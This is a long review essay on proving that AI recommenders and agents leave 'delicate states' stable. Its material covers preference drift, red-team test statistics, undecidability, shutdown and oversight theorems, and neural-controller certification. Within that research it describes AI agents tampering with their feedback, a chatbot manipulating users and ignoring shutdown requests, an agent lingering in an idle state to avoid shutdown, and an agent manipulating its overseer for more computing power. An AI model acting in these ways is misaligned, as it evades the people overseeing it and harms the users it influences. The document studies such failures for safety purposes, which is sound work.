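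The recommenders did themselves affect the Amazon market as a whole. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales. With one recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In a sample of products, coffee sold 36 per cent more when users followed that recommender 80 per cent of the time rather than 20 per cent, and every other product sold less.

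The comparison with users who ignore the recommender separates these two findings. The equivalent test in the news service would be to run it without recommendations. But its readers change only when the recommender shows them something, so their interests would stay fixed. The simulator has no friends, schools or rival newspapers, and interests never fade on their own, so it leaves out the competing influences that might keep real beliefs stable.

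Replacing hand-written rules with language models does not necessarily solve the problem. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate 50 film viewers and showed them only action and horror films. The simulated viewers then rated 500 randomly selected films. They tended to give higher ratings to the two genres they had been shown, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The paper presents this as evidence that its simulator reproduces the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see repeatedly. But the simulated viewers may only be reproducing what their training text says about people, so the result cannot also serve as evidence that real viewers' tastes are unstable.

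### Experiments on real people

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large unintended effect in a field experiment in China. A short-video platform with over 400 million daily users wanted to discourage late-night viewing, so twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week in 2022, the platform ranked the clips slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and stopped doing so for each user after one clip had appeared. The researchers followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others.

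Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the group with the boost, and total use rose by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos because it had rarely shown them any. Users' responses to the clips supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content.

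This shows that a well-meant change to a recommender can have the opposite of its intended effect, but it does not show that tastes are unstable. According to the researchers, the users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender detected them. There was also an incentive for the influence, since the platform's ranking favours videos that people will watch for longer. The episode does show why instability is hard to find in a platform's records, because whether a recommender creates a liking for celebrities or uncovers one, the records show more celebrity videos recommended and more of them watched.

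Surveys can measure opinions directly, but the result depends on when the experiment begins. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on users' political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that on X, switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2 per cent regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. If an algorithm has already changed its users, switching it off may have no measurable effect, so a null result like the one at Meta is weak evidence that political attitudes are stable.

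The best evidence that people's attitudes don't drift easily comes from the YouTube-like site mentioned earlier. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments, with 8,883 participants, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In the slanted version, most of the videos offered after each choice shared the viewpoint of the one just watched, while the balanced version offered equal numbers from each side. The slant changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but it barely changed their attitudes. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of increasingly extreme videos and also found little effect. However, each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes.

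### From drift to harm

Even a well-measured change in behaviour may not be a change in taste. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) analyses a model in which users' interests stay fixed for a whole session while the recommender adapts to them. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. A deliberate part of the listener's mind decides whether to start listening, and an impulsive part decides how long to continue.

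Suppose the singer keeps the listener on for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 10 (invented numbers). The platform then earns more by recommending the singer as long as the listener accepts the singer's songs more than a third of the time. A listener who turns down half of them still stays for 15 minutes on average, so the platform keeps recommending them. An observer might conclude that the recommender had made this person fonder of the singer, although the listener's interests never changed. Shirali also cites evidence that real users adjust what they click on to shape their feeds, which makes clicks an even less direct guide to tastes.

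When tastes really do change, someone still has to decide whether the change is bad. Tastes also change without recommenders, so Carroll and colleagues use the change that would occur under random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender, as their benchmark for harmless change. They call this change "natural preference shifts". Farquhar and colleagues instead cite drift under random recommendations as a sign that their simulated environment is unstable. Measuring the drift is not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

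Carroll and colleagues treat large departures from their benchmark as a reason to investigate. They do not claim that the benchmark defines good change, and they accept that it will flag some harmless recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues do not score their readers' preferences, because they do not know what desirable behaviour for those preferences would be. In their ice-cream example they could subtract 11 points for pushing a person into a river, but they have no comparable number for a reader who has lost interest in gardening. Their simulation therefore shows drift that the agent has no incentive to cause, but it shows instability in the full sense, which requires a bad outcome, only if we judge the drift to be unwelcome.

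That judgement is easier when designers can define damage, as Uesato and colleagues did with their numerical test for tampering with the feedback blocks.

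## Why stability is hard to prove

The block experiment measured tampering rates for a few trained agents on one task. Proving that a state is stable also requires covering behaviour that nobody has tried. Farquhar and colleagues note that anything manipulable is, by definition, unstable under some possible behaviour. They conclude that proving stability is "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

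They give no formula, but the claim that a delicate state *Z* is stable can take this form:

for every behaviour *b* in *B*, P(*Z* ends in *H* if the agent follows *b*) ≤ *d*

Here *B* is the class of behaviours the claim covers, *H* is the set of harmful values of the delicate state, and *d* is the highest acceptable chance of harm. To prove the claim, an investigator has to show that no behaviour in *B* has a chance of causing harm greater than *d*, whereas a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

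A useful claim needs a *B* somewhere between every policy and only the policy of doing nothing. If *B* contains every policy, it contains the one a manipulator would choose, so no manipulable state can pass. Almost any state passes when doing nothing is the only policy in *B*, but we then learn nothing about a working recommender.

Whether something counts as stable also depends on *d*. In the ice-cream example, the agent that moved at random 10 per cent of the time pushed the person into the river in about 5 per cent of runs. The person's position is stable under that agent if *d* is 10 per cent, but not if *d* is 1 per cent.

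### Which behaviours, and which harms

If *B* is every policy that the training objective favours, stability can depend on small details of the objective, even in the ice-cream example. Barging first and then taking the long way ties for the best score there, so *B* contains barging and the person's position is unstable. With a slight discount on later rewards, *B* no longer contains barging and the position counts as stable, although the path and the river are the same.

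Training also keeps changing the policy. A new recommender chooses almost at random but is much more accurate a few months later. In the simulated news service, context swapping reduced drift early in training but eventually increased it, so an early test would have favoured the wrong method. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes verifying a fixed system from verifying that a certified property persists once the system can modify itself. A company that retrains its recommender every week has a version of the second problem, even if the recommender never modifies its own code.

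Defining *H* is harder for some delicate states than for others. For the program that computes an agent's reward, designers can define harm exactly, as any change to the code, even if they cannot enforce a penalty for it. For a reader's political views, people have not agreed on which values of the state count as harmful.

Research on verifying AI systems mostly takes the definition of harm as given. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that decides whether programs may run, and notes that the forbidden act is a specified event, "not a model of harm". In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) also start from a given example of a dangerous program, because they think danger is partly subjective. Alice may call a program safe if it harms Bob but not her, and both may agree that a program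 is safe without noticing that it harms Eve.

Investigators could limit *H* to outcomes that almost everyone would call bad, such as a reader coming to support political violence. That makes the claim easier to state and prove, but it no longer covers the reader who lost interest in gardening. They could instead count any large drift as harmful. With a limit of 0.1 on the drift measure used earlier, 500 crime stories in a row would exceed the limit (0.12) and alternating topics would not (0.004). But a reader who took up astronomy and was glad they did would exceed it too.

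Evaluators can use *H* to test the agent, but including *H* in the reward would give the agent an incentive to control the delicate state, as impact penalties do.

### Models of people, and effects that build up

The probability in the claim refers to the real world, but a mathematical proof covers only a model of it. Engineers know roughly how a computer will respond to a program because they designed it to respond that way. A proof about readers, whom nobody designed, would require a model of how their tastes respond to every sequence of articles that *B* allows. In markets, other traders also notice what an agent is doing and adapt, so a model fitted to last year's trading may be wrong this year.

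Experiments can partly replace the model. They cannot determine path-specific effects over several steps, but the stability claim concerns the total effect of a behaviour on the delicate state. Researchers can measure that by randomly assigning people to the behaviour, as the X study did with its two feeds. Each experiment covers only the behaviour it tests, however, so to extend the result, researchers need a reason to think they have tested the worst behaviour in *B*. They have one in the simulated news service, where repetition drives the drift, so testing recommenders that always show a single topic would roughly cover the others. It is unknown whether real people respond in such an orderly way.

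Experiments are harder when harm builds up over time. In the earlier example with two topics, a single crime story shifts the reader's interests by less than two millionths on the drift measure, but 500 of them shift those interests by 0.12. An evaluator who checked each recommendation separately would pass every one. Rare accidents also add up. If each session with an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of harm in at least one of 1,000 sessions is 63 per cent.

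How quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Suppose the task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten of its test attempts at each. The developers want to be 97.5 per cent confident that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results justify that confidence for up to 169 attempts in deployment. If the agent keeps its progress, they justify it for only 10.

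That work concerns dangerous abilities, but the same question arises for tastes. A one-day test would show most of what a year would do if a reader's interests returned to normal overnight, but very little if each day started where the last one ended. Some effects seem to last, as with the X users whose views did not move back when the researchers switched the algorithm off.

### Proxies nobody has listed

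The mace-selling agent behaved like a manipulator because players' knowledge was a proxy for their ranking of the weapons. If an agent has such a proxy, *B* has to include behaviour as effective as manipulation. A proof must therefore deal with every possible proxy, including any variables that the designers left out of their diagram.

Farquhar and colleagues connect this problem to stability with an example in which the content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, would also radicalise them. A recommender that only looks for interesting content would then radicalise the user as reliably as one that was trying to. They suggest examining the mutual information between the delicate state and the reward, which doesn't require anyone to name the proxy. However, users' tastes help determine their clicks, so the two share information in any recommender that works.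 The measure would flag nearly all of them, whether or not their users' tastes are stable.

### What a clean test can show

An evaluator who cannot prove the claim can test it. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of doing harm in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

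(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Doctors have long used this rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, to help surgeons read reports of operations without complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Kaur calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1 per cent takes 299 prompts with no harmful output.

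If a company plans a million deployments of the agent, the expected number of harms is a million times the rate. The bound on the rate therefore also bounds the expected number of harms.

| Trials, all without harm | Upper bound on the harm rate | Expected harms in a million deployments, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
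| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true number of harms may be zero in every row, but a thousand clean trials cannot rule out thousands of harms, and that would be a large study if each trial followed a person for months. The company would need about 58 million clean trials to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any harm in a million deployments is below 5 per cent.

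Evaluators can learn more from each trial by trying to provoke harm. Kaur compares a set of fixed prompts with a procedure that would provoke harm 90 per cent of the time from an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time from a safe one. If one attempt with that procedure provokes no harm, the result is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts that produce no harm, when the harm being tested for occurs once in 1,000 prompts. In a stability test, this would mean choosing the readers and topics most likely to go wrong, which are difficult to identify when the proxies are unknown.

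Forecasting is another way to extend a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast bad behaviour at up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This helps with rare failures in answers to single queries, but a change in someone's tastes does not appear in any one answer.

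The bound of 3/*n* also applies only to the behaviour under test. Suppose *B* contains 1,000 policies, of which 999 are harmless and one always does harm. An evaluator who picks a policy at random for each of 300 trials has a 74 per cent chance of never picking the harmful one. The evaluator would then report, correctly, that the average harm rate is below 1 per cent. But the stability claim would still be false, because it covers every policy in *B*.

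Trials that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. An evaluator who follows 1,000 readers through the same quiet month has tested many readers but only one month. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a hidden factor makes every attempt in a campaign succeed with probability *r* and otherwise makes them all fail. An agent that has to pass two stages in two attempts then succeeds with probability *r*, whereas it would succeed with probability *r*² if the attempts were independent. If *r* is 1 per cent, these probabilities are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

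### When the setting changes

Even a perfect test estimates *p* only under the conditions of the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender harms 1 adult in 100,000 and 1 teenager in 100. If the company tests it on 3,000 adults, there is a 97 per cent chance that none of them is harmed. In that case the upper bound on *p* is 1 in 1,000, which implies at most 1,000 harms among a million users. But the bound is valid only for adults, and if a fifth of the million users are teenagers, the expected number of harms is about 2,000.

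Kaur lists three conditions for carrying a test result over to deployment. The test needs enough trials, its inputs have to represent those the system will meet in use, and a pass has to reflect a general property of the system rather than success on those particular inputs. More trials help only with the first condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make an assumption similar to the other two, which they call the transport assumption, and state that their audit does not test it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volumes, as in the table above, but restricts the calculation to independent queries under fixed conditions.

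A recommender violates that restriction in normal use because the articles it recommends change its readers. After a year, its readers have changed from what they were when its developers tested it.

### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that proofs of AI safety face a more basic barrier, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that if a yes-or-no question about what a program does has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no single procedure can answer it correctly, in a finite time, for every program. The theorem does not cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

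*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. For any program *T*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* finishes, harms someone. The new program does harm exactly when *T* finishes. A perfect detector of harm could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to agents that interact with a simulated environment and receive random inputs.

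Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks even numbers one by one from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Under Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, no such number exists. The program therefore never opens the safe if and only if the conjecture is true. In a simulation, it ran for a million steps without opening the safe, but this does not settle whether it ever will. The stability claim has the same asymmetry, because watching a program can reveal a violation but can never show that none will occur.

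The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) stress this distinction in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and propose building systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve them. They also note that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation. If its input has *L* bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. With 20 bits that is about a million checks, but with 300 bits it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Running the network in a loop, as agents do, can make it undecidable again whether the system is aligned, unless the designers limit the number of steps. Melo and colleagues add that such a limit makes the question decidable but does not make the system aligned.

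Franco and Gershenson agree that a claim about a single agent could in principle be proved. But they prove that any fixed certification method that never approves an unsafe agent must fail to approve some safe ones. They also show that limits on an agent's memory, on the size of the values it handles and on running time make safety decidable, though still impractical to check in general. For example, if an agent remembers the last ten digits it received, a verifier that can only run the agent, without reading its code, must in the worst case examine 10,000,000,009 contexts to confirm that the agent is safe.

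These results concern worst cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching the first 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe, and the paper describes the obstruction as "adversarial, not typical". Alfonseca and colleagues are less hopeful about restricted designs, arguing that a superintelligent machine would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as input, so methods for restricted programs could not be used on it. Their argument is about which machines people will want to build, and it hardly applies to a news recommender that picks ten articles from a catalogue.

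Undecidability is a smaller obstacle to proving stability than it first seems. The recommender that shows each reader their favourite topic is a few lines of code, and it is easy to prove what it will display. Whether the display narrows readers' tastes depends on the readers, and Rice's theorem does not apply to them. Researchers have since proved results for some restricted cases, which is consistent with the theorem. Franco and Gershenson's warning that agents which are safe alone can be unsafe together is more relevant. Two recommenders might each leave a reader's tastes unchanged when used alone but change them when used together, so a proof about one would not establish stability for a reader who uses both.

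### Where stability may be a fair assumption

Farquhar and colleagues' two candidates for stability are isolated systems and political preferences, which they think already withstand competitive pressures.

Isolating the reward program from the agent removes most of the obstacles. If nothing the agent does can affect the program, the claim holds even if *B* contains every policy. Designers can define *H* as any change to the program's code, and they need no model of human beings. They do need to show that the isolation is real, which has its own engineering difficulties, but engineers can inspect a computer much more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a reader.

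However, isolating the program does not isolate its inputs. Uesato and colleagues' agents could corrupt their feedback by bumping into a block, without changing any code. Designers also cannot cut a recommender off from the readers whose clicks earn its reward, because it would then have no one to recommend anything to.

The argument from competing pressures is that political beliefs have already survived campaigners, newspapers and relatives, so one more influence that isn't deliberate should have little effect. If people resist each of these pressures separately, including the deliberate ones, their beliefs are hard to manipulate and so not delicate in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. There is then much less need to remove the agent's incentive to influence those beliefs.

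But people's beliefs may hold firm only because the pressures on them roughly cancel out. Suppose a person receives 100 equal nudges, each as likely to push one way as the other. The typical net effect is about 10 nudges. If one feed supplies all 100 and they all push the same way, the net effect is 100. A recommender with no political objective could do this if one side's articles happened to get more clicks from that reader. In that case, beliefs that had lasted for years among competing sources would not be stable once a single source replaced many of them. In the X experiment, party loyalty held but opinions on current issues moved, which fits an intermediate view that some political attitudes are much better protected than others.

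## Proofs that hold in restricted cases, 2023 to 2026

### States the agent cannot reach

Stability is easiest to prove for isolated systems, because a correct causal influence diagram can be enough. Carey (2024) proved this in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, as part of a wider result about side effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if changing it is a means to reward. Carey defined an impact incentive to cover side effects as well.

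The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy π′ that the designers choose. Let *W*(π, ε) be the value of the variable when the agent follows policy π and chance events turn out as ε. The designers also choose a distance δ between values and a threshold *c*. There is an impact incentive on *W* if, for every optimal policy π, some course of chance events gives

δ(*W*(π, ε), *W*(π′, ε)) > *c*

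The redesigned recommender earns the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. When the model predicted 40 clicks for political posts and 35 for apolitical ones, the only optimal policy was to show political posts, which hardened the user's opinions. This example assumes that the baseline is to show apolitical posts, which leave the opinions mild, and that the distance between mild and hardened opinions is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, there is an impact incentive on the opinions, although there is no instrumental control incentive. If the model instead predicts 45 clicks for apolitical posts, the optimal policy is the baseline and the impact incentive disappears.

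Both cases have the same diagram, so a diagram can show only whether an impact incentive is possible. Carey proves that it is possible if and only if paths of arrows lead from the decision to both the variable and a reward. The paths need to share only their starting point. If both exist, it is easy to choose numbers that produce the incentive. Suppose the decision is 0 or 1, and the variable and the reward both copy it. Every optimal policy chooses 1, so the variable differs from its value under a baseline that chooses 0.

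If either path is missing, there is no impact incentive, but the protection depends greatly on which one. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the variable takes the same value whatever the agent does, so it is stable even against a manipulator, like the reward program on a separate, locked computer.

An agent's actions may have a path to the variable but none to the reward, as with a recommender that earns a flat fee per article, whatever it shows. Every policy is optimal for this recommender, including the baseline, so by definition it has no impact incentive, but it may still show a reader 500 crime stories in a row.

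Ties cause a similar problem in the ice-cream example, where barging can tie for the best score. Another optimal policy spares the person, so there is no impact incentive on the person's position, but an optimal agent might still push them in. Ruling out an impact incentive therefore proves stability only when there is no path from the agent to the delicate state. A recommender can never meet that condition because it affects its readers.

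The wider definition, the impact incentive, repairs a weakness of the narrower one, the instrumental control incentive. Whether the narrower one is possible depends on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey's example is a Q-learning system that acts over two steps. If the agent is the whole system, the next state lies between its action and its reward, so an instrumental control incentive on that state is possible. If the agent is only the component that picks the action with the highest estimated value, its goal is the estimate, and the next state is a side effect. The program and any damage it does are the same in both cases. An impact incentive is possible in both, because the next state and the goal are downstream of the action.

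Impact is hard to measure because its definition compares the same reader under two policies, and each reader can experience only one. Carey points out that an impact measure can instead compare the variable's distribution across many readers under each policy, which an experiment can reveal. However, this comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If one feed makes half its readers fond of crime stories, and another feed would do the same to the other half, the two distributions are identical even though every reader's taste depends on the feed.

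### An agent that someone can switch off

Any proof about readers has to allow for some influence on them. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) asked what protects a person who is affected by an agent but can ask it to shut down. In their shutdown problem, the agent first acts. A human overseer then sees some of what has happened and either requests shutdown or doesn't. The agent acts again, and either shuts down, along with any other agents it created, or continues. The overseer ends up with a level of welfare *U*, where 0 is neutral.

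The overseer's average welfare is guaranteed not to fall below 0 if three conditions hold:

- The agent is obedient: it is certain to shut down if the overseer asks. This includes requests that the overseer would never actually make.
- The overseer is vigilant: they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they have seen, letting the agent carry on is worse on average than shutting it down. The agent must not undermine this.
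- The agent is cautious: shutting it down would leave the overseer with an average welfare of at least 0.

The proof has two cases. When carrying on is worse than shutdown, a vigilant overseer asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the overseer gets the welfare that shutdown gives. Otherwise, the overseer does at least as well as under shutdown. The overseer's average welfare across all situations is therefore at least the average under shutdown, which is 0 or above by the caution condition.

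Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to the half of its users who want to talk and −1 to the half who would rather stop. Shutting down is worth 0 to everyone. Users normally ask for what they want, but the chatbot can manipulate them into asking for the opposite.

| What the chatbot does | User who wants to talk | User who wants to stop | Average | Condition that fails |
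|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves users alone and obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | None |
| Leaves users alone and never shuts down | 1 | −1 | 0 | Obedience |
| Manipulates users and obeys | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Vigilance |
| Manipulates users and does the opposite of what they ask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Obedience |

The last chatbot does as well as the first because its manipulation and its disobedience cancel out. Carey and Everitt also consider a user who only wants the chatbot to obey, and the last chatbot scores −1 with that user.

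All four chatbots are cautious, because shutting them down harms nobody. Now suppose that a chatbot's pleasant company has led a user to drift away from their friends, though the chatbot had no incentive to cause this. In invented numbers, the user's welfare is −1 if the chatbot continues and −3 if it shuts down. A vigilant user lets it continue, because −1 is better than −3, so even an obedient chatbot is never told to shut down. The user is still below the neutral level of 0. Caution rules this case out, because it requires welfare after shutdown to be at least 0.

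In this theorem, caution limits the harm that the agent's ordinary actions can leave behind, as stability does for a path-specific objective. But caution concerns one agent's actual policy, whereas stability covers a whole class of behaviour. Caution also counts deliberate influence along with accidents, and it constrains only an average. If shutting an agent down would leave nine users in ten at +1 and the tenth at −5, the average is 0.4 and the agent is cautious. Carey and Everitt accept that their conditions would allow an agent to cure cancer while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power.

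The theorem removes the need to predict how people's tastes respond to every article, because the overseer can react to what happens. But designers still need to define harm, because vigilance and caution both depend on the overseer's true welfare, which designers cannot write down for a subtle state. Carey and Everitt observe that if designers could write it down, they could train the agent to maximise it and would have much less use for shutdown requests.

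They suggest approximations instead. AI advisers that debate a plan's merits might help overseers stay vigilant, and attainable utility preservation might help make agents cautious. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with certainty. Vigilance would be very hard for a reader whose interests shift imperceptibly with each article.

Carey and Everitt also examined what indifference achieves by itself. Under a version of Taylor's rule, an agent prepares for a shutdown request but ignores its own influence on whether the request comes. This is a path-specific objective in which the request is the protected state. They prove that this training goal can produce an agent that meets all three conditions if some obedient policy exists, the agent's best policies are cautious, and those policies leave the overseer vigilant. The training goal itself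 provides only the obedience. The last assumption is a stability condition on the overseer's judgement, because it requires that an agent with no incentive to influence the request doesn't happen to impair the judgement behind it.

### The same agent in slightly different surroundings

An agent that shuts down in testing may not do so in use. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, asked whether an agent that does not resist shutdown stays that way when its environment changes slightly. They call this property "stability", which is a different sense of the word from Farquhar and colleagues'. They avoid having to define harm by considering one precise failure, which is not reaching any of a set of safe states. The designers choose these states, such as being switched off, and the agent cannot leave them once it enters.

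Their first result covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. It needs a measure of how different two environments are. The bisimulation distance treats two states as close if each action earns nearly the same reward in both and leads to places that are themselves close:

*d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = the largest value, over all actions, of *c*ᵣ × (difference in reward) + *c*ₜ × (distance between the places the action leads to)

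The weights *c*ᵣ and *c*ₜ add up to 1. The distance appears on both sides of the equation, so it depends on everything that can happen later. When an action can lead to several states, the second term is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other.

Suppose two environments each have three states in a row. The first state gives no reward, the second gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 1.1 in the other, and nothing more happens in the third. With a weight of 0.1 on differences in reward and 0.9 on differences in where states lead, the middle states are 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 apart, because only their rewards differ. The first states are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 apart, because they differ only in where they lead. The distance between the environments is the largest distance from any state to its nearest counterpart in the other environment, which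 is 0.01 here.

Gunter and colleagues consider an environment in which every policy within ε of the best possible score reaches a safe state in at most *N* steps on average, from any starting point. They prove that a similar bound holds in any environment less than some distance δ from the first, provided no unsafe state there lies within √δ of a safe one. In such an environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best score reaches a safe state in at most *N* + 1 steps on average. For example, if good policies shut down within an average of 20 steps in testing, good policies in a sufficiently similar environment that meets this condition shut down within an average of 21.

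The result is false without the condition about nearby unsafe states. Gunter and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that starts from an environment where every near-optimal policy soon switches the agent off. They change the environment so that the agent instead enters an idle state, from which it has a tiny chance at each step of waking up and going back to collect more reward. Because the agent almost never wakes, this state gives nearly the same reward as being off and leads to nearly the same place, so the change can be arbitrarily small in bisimulation distance. Yet near-optimal policies in the new environment never reach a safe state.

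If the chance of waking at each step is 1 in 1,000, the agent stays idle for 1,000 steps on average. A tester who watched it for 100 steps would see nothing wrong nine times out of ten. Researchers running evolution experiments on digital organisms have observed similar behaviour.

The theorem shows only that a suitable δ exists, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be too small to be useful. Their definition of safety is also weak. Adding a 1 in *N* chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment safe by this definition, because the agent then stops after at most *N* steps on average, even though it may do damage or resist shutdown before it stops.

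The second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model after training. The model doesn't have to be optimal for anything or have a known reward function. The state consists of the embedding of the text so far (a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model) and facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce. Safety is the probability that the model eventually reaches a safe state, so a small chance of failure is allowed.

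The result relies on the fact that the model's choices change gradually as the embedding moves. Let *b* be a limit on how fast they change. The size of a change to the environment is then

½ × (number of states) × *b* × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the environment's own probabilities)

For small enough changes, Gunter and colleagues prove that the probability of shutting down falls by less than this size multiplied by

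1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

Here λ measures how slowly the agent stops. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step, λ is 0.9. With one safe state, the multiplier is then 10 × 11 = 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 1.1 percentage points. If the chance of stopping is 1 per cent, the multiplier is 100 × 101 = 10,100, and the bound for the same change is 101 percentage points, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 100.

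The problem also grows with the number of states. With a million possible states, the first formula multiplies the movement of the embeddings by half a million. Gunter and colleagues add that a more capable model will be better at telling tests from real use, so its embeddings of the two will lie further apart. Developers can at least measure this distance.

These theorems address the problem that a test covers only the conditions tested, but they depend on safe states that the agent cannot leave, such as being switched off. The recommender has no equivalent safe state to reach, because a reader whose tastes are unharmed today can still be harmed by next month's articles.

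### Functions that never rise

Control theory offers a way to deal with harm that builds up over time. A Lyapunov function assigns a number *V* to every state of a system, with *V* equal to 0 at the desired resting point and positive everywhere else. The proof shows that *V* never rises along any path the system can take. For example, if *x* changes at the rate −*x* and *V* = *x*², then *V* changes at the rate 2*x* × (−*x*) = −2*x*², which is never positive.

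This proves, without simulating any paths, that a system starting with *x* between −1 and 1 always stays in that range. Small steps that an evaluator would not notice cannot add up to a large movement away from the resting point, because none of them raises *V*. If every harmful state has a higher *V* than the starting state, the system can never reach one.

Finding *V* is harder when a neural network controls the system. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train a second neural network to serve as *V*. Its graph is made of flat pieces, each covering one region of the possible states. Each piece is lowest at a corner of its region, so checking the corners is enough to prove that *V* is positive throughout. To prove that *V* falls, their program calculates limits on its rate of change in each region, splitting the region further when the limits are too loose. The program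 adds points where *V* fails a check to the training data, then repeats the training and checks until none fail.

Yarbrough and colleagues certified a neural network that controls an inverted pendulum, a system with two variables, in 11 seconds. Certifying a controller for a two-joint robot arm, which has four variables, took about 53 minutes. The arm's certificate covers joint angles up to 22.5 degrees from the resting position. The largest system they certified without a neural controller was a ten-variable model of an epidemic spreading through a network. They also proved that checking a candidate *V* of this kind is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

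Other methods handle larger controlled systems. *Hyperlyve* certifies an entire region given in advance, while *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) looks for as large a region as possible from which the controller brings the system back to rest. Its largest examples, including a drone that moves in a vertical plane, have six variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) covers a drone with ten variables, steered by a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its certificate relies on contraction, meaning that neighbouring paths draw closer together. In simulations from 100 random starting points, some paths left the certified region. The controller brought them back, but the proof does not cover them.

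It is often hard to find an ordinary Lyapunov function *V* for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) allows *V* to rise temporarily, provided that a weighted combination of its values over several steps falls. This makes a certificate easier to construct, but the system may move away from its resting point before returning.

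All these proofs need equations for whatever the agent controls. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a benchmark for certifying a drone's controller, which the team behind the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN proposed. The benchmark replaces the drone's real equations with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone. A certificate therefore holds for the imitation, and applies to the drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

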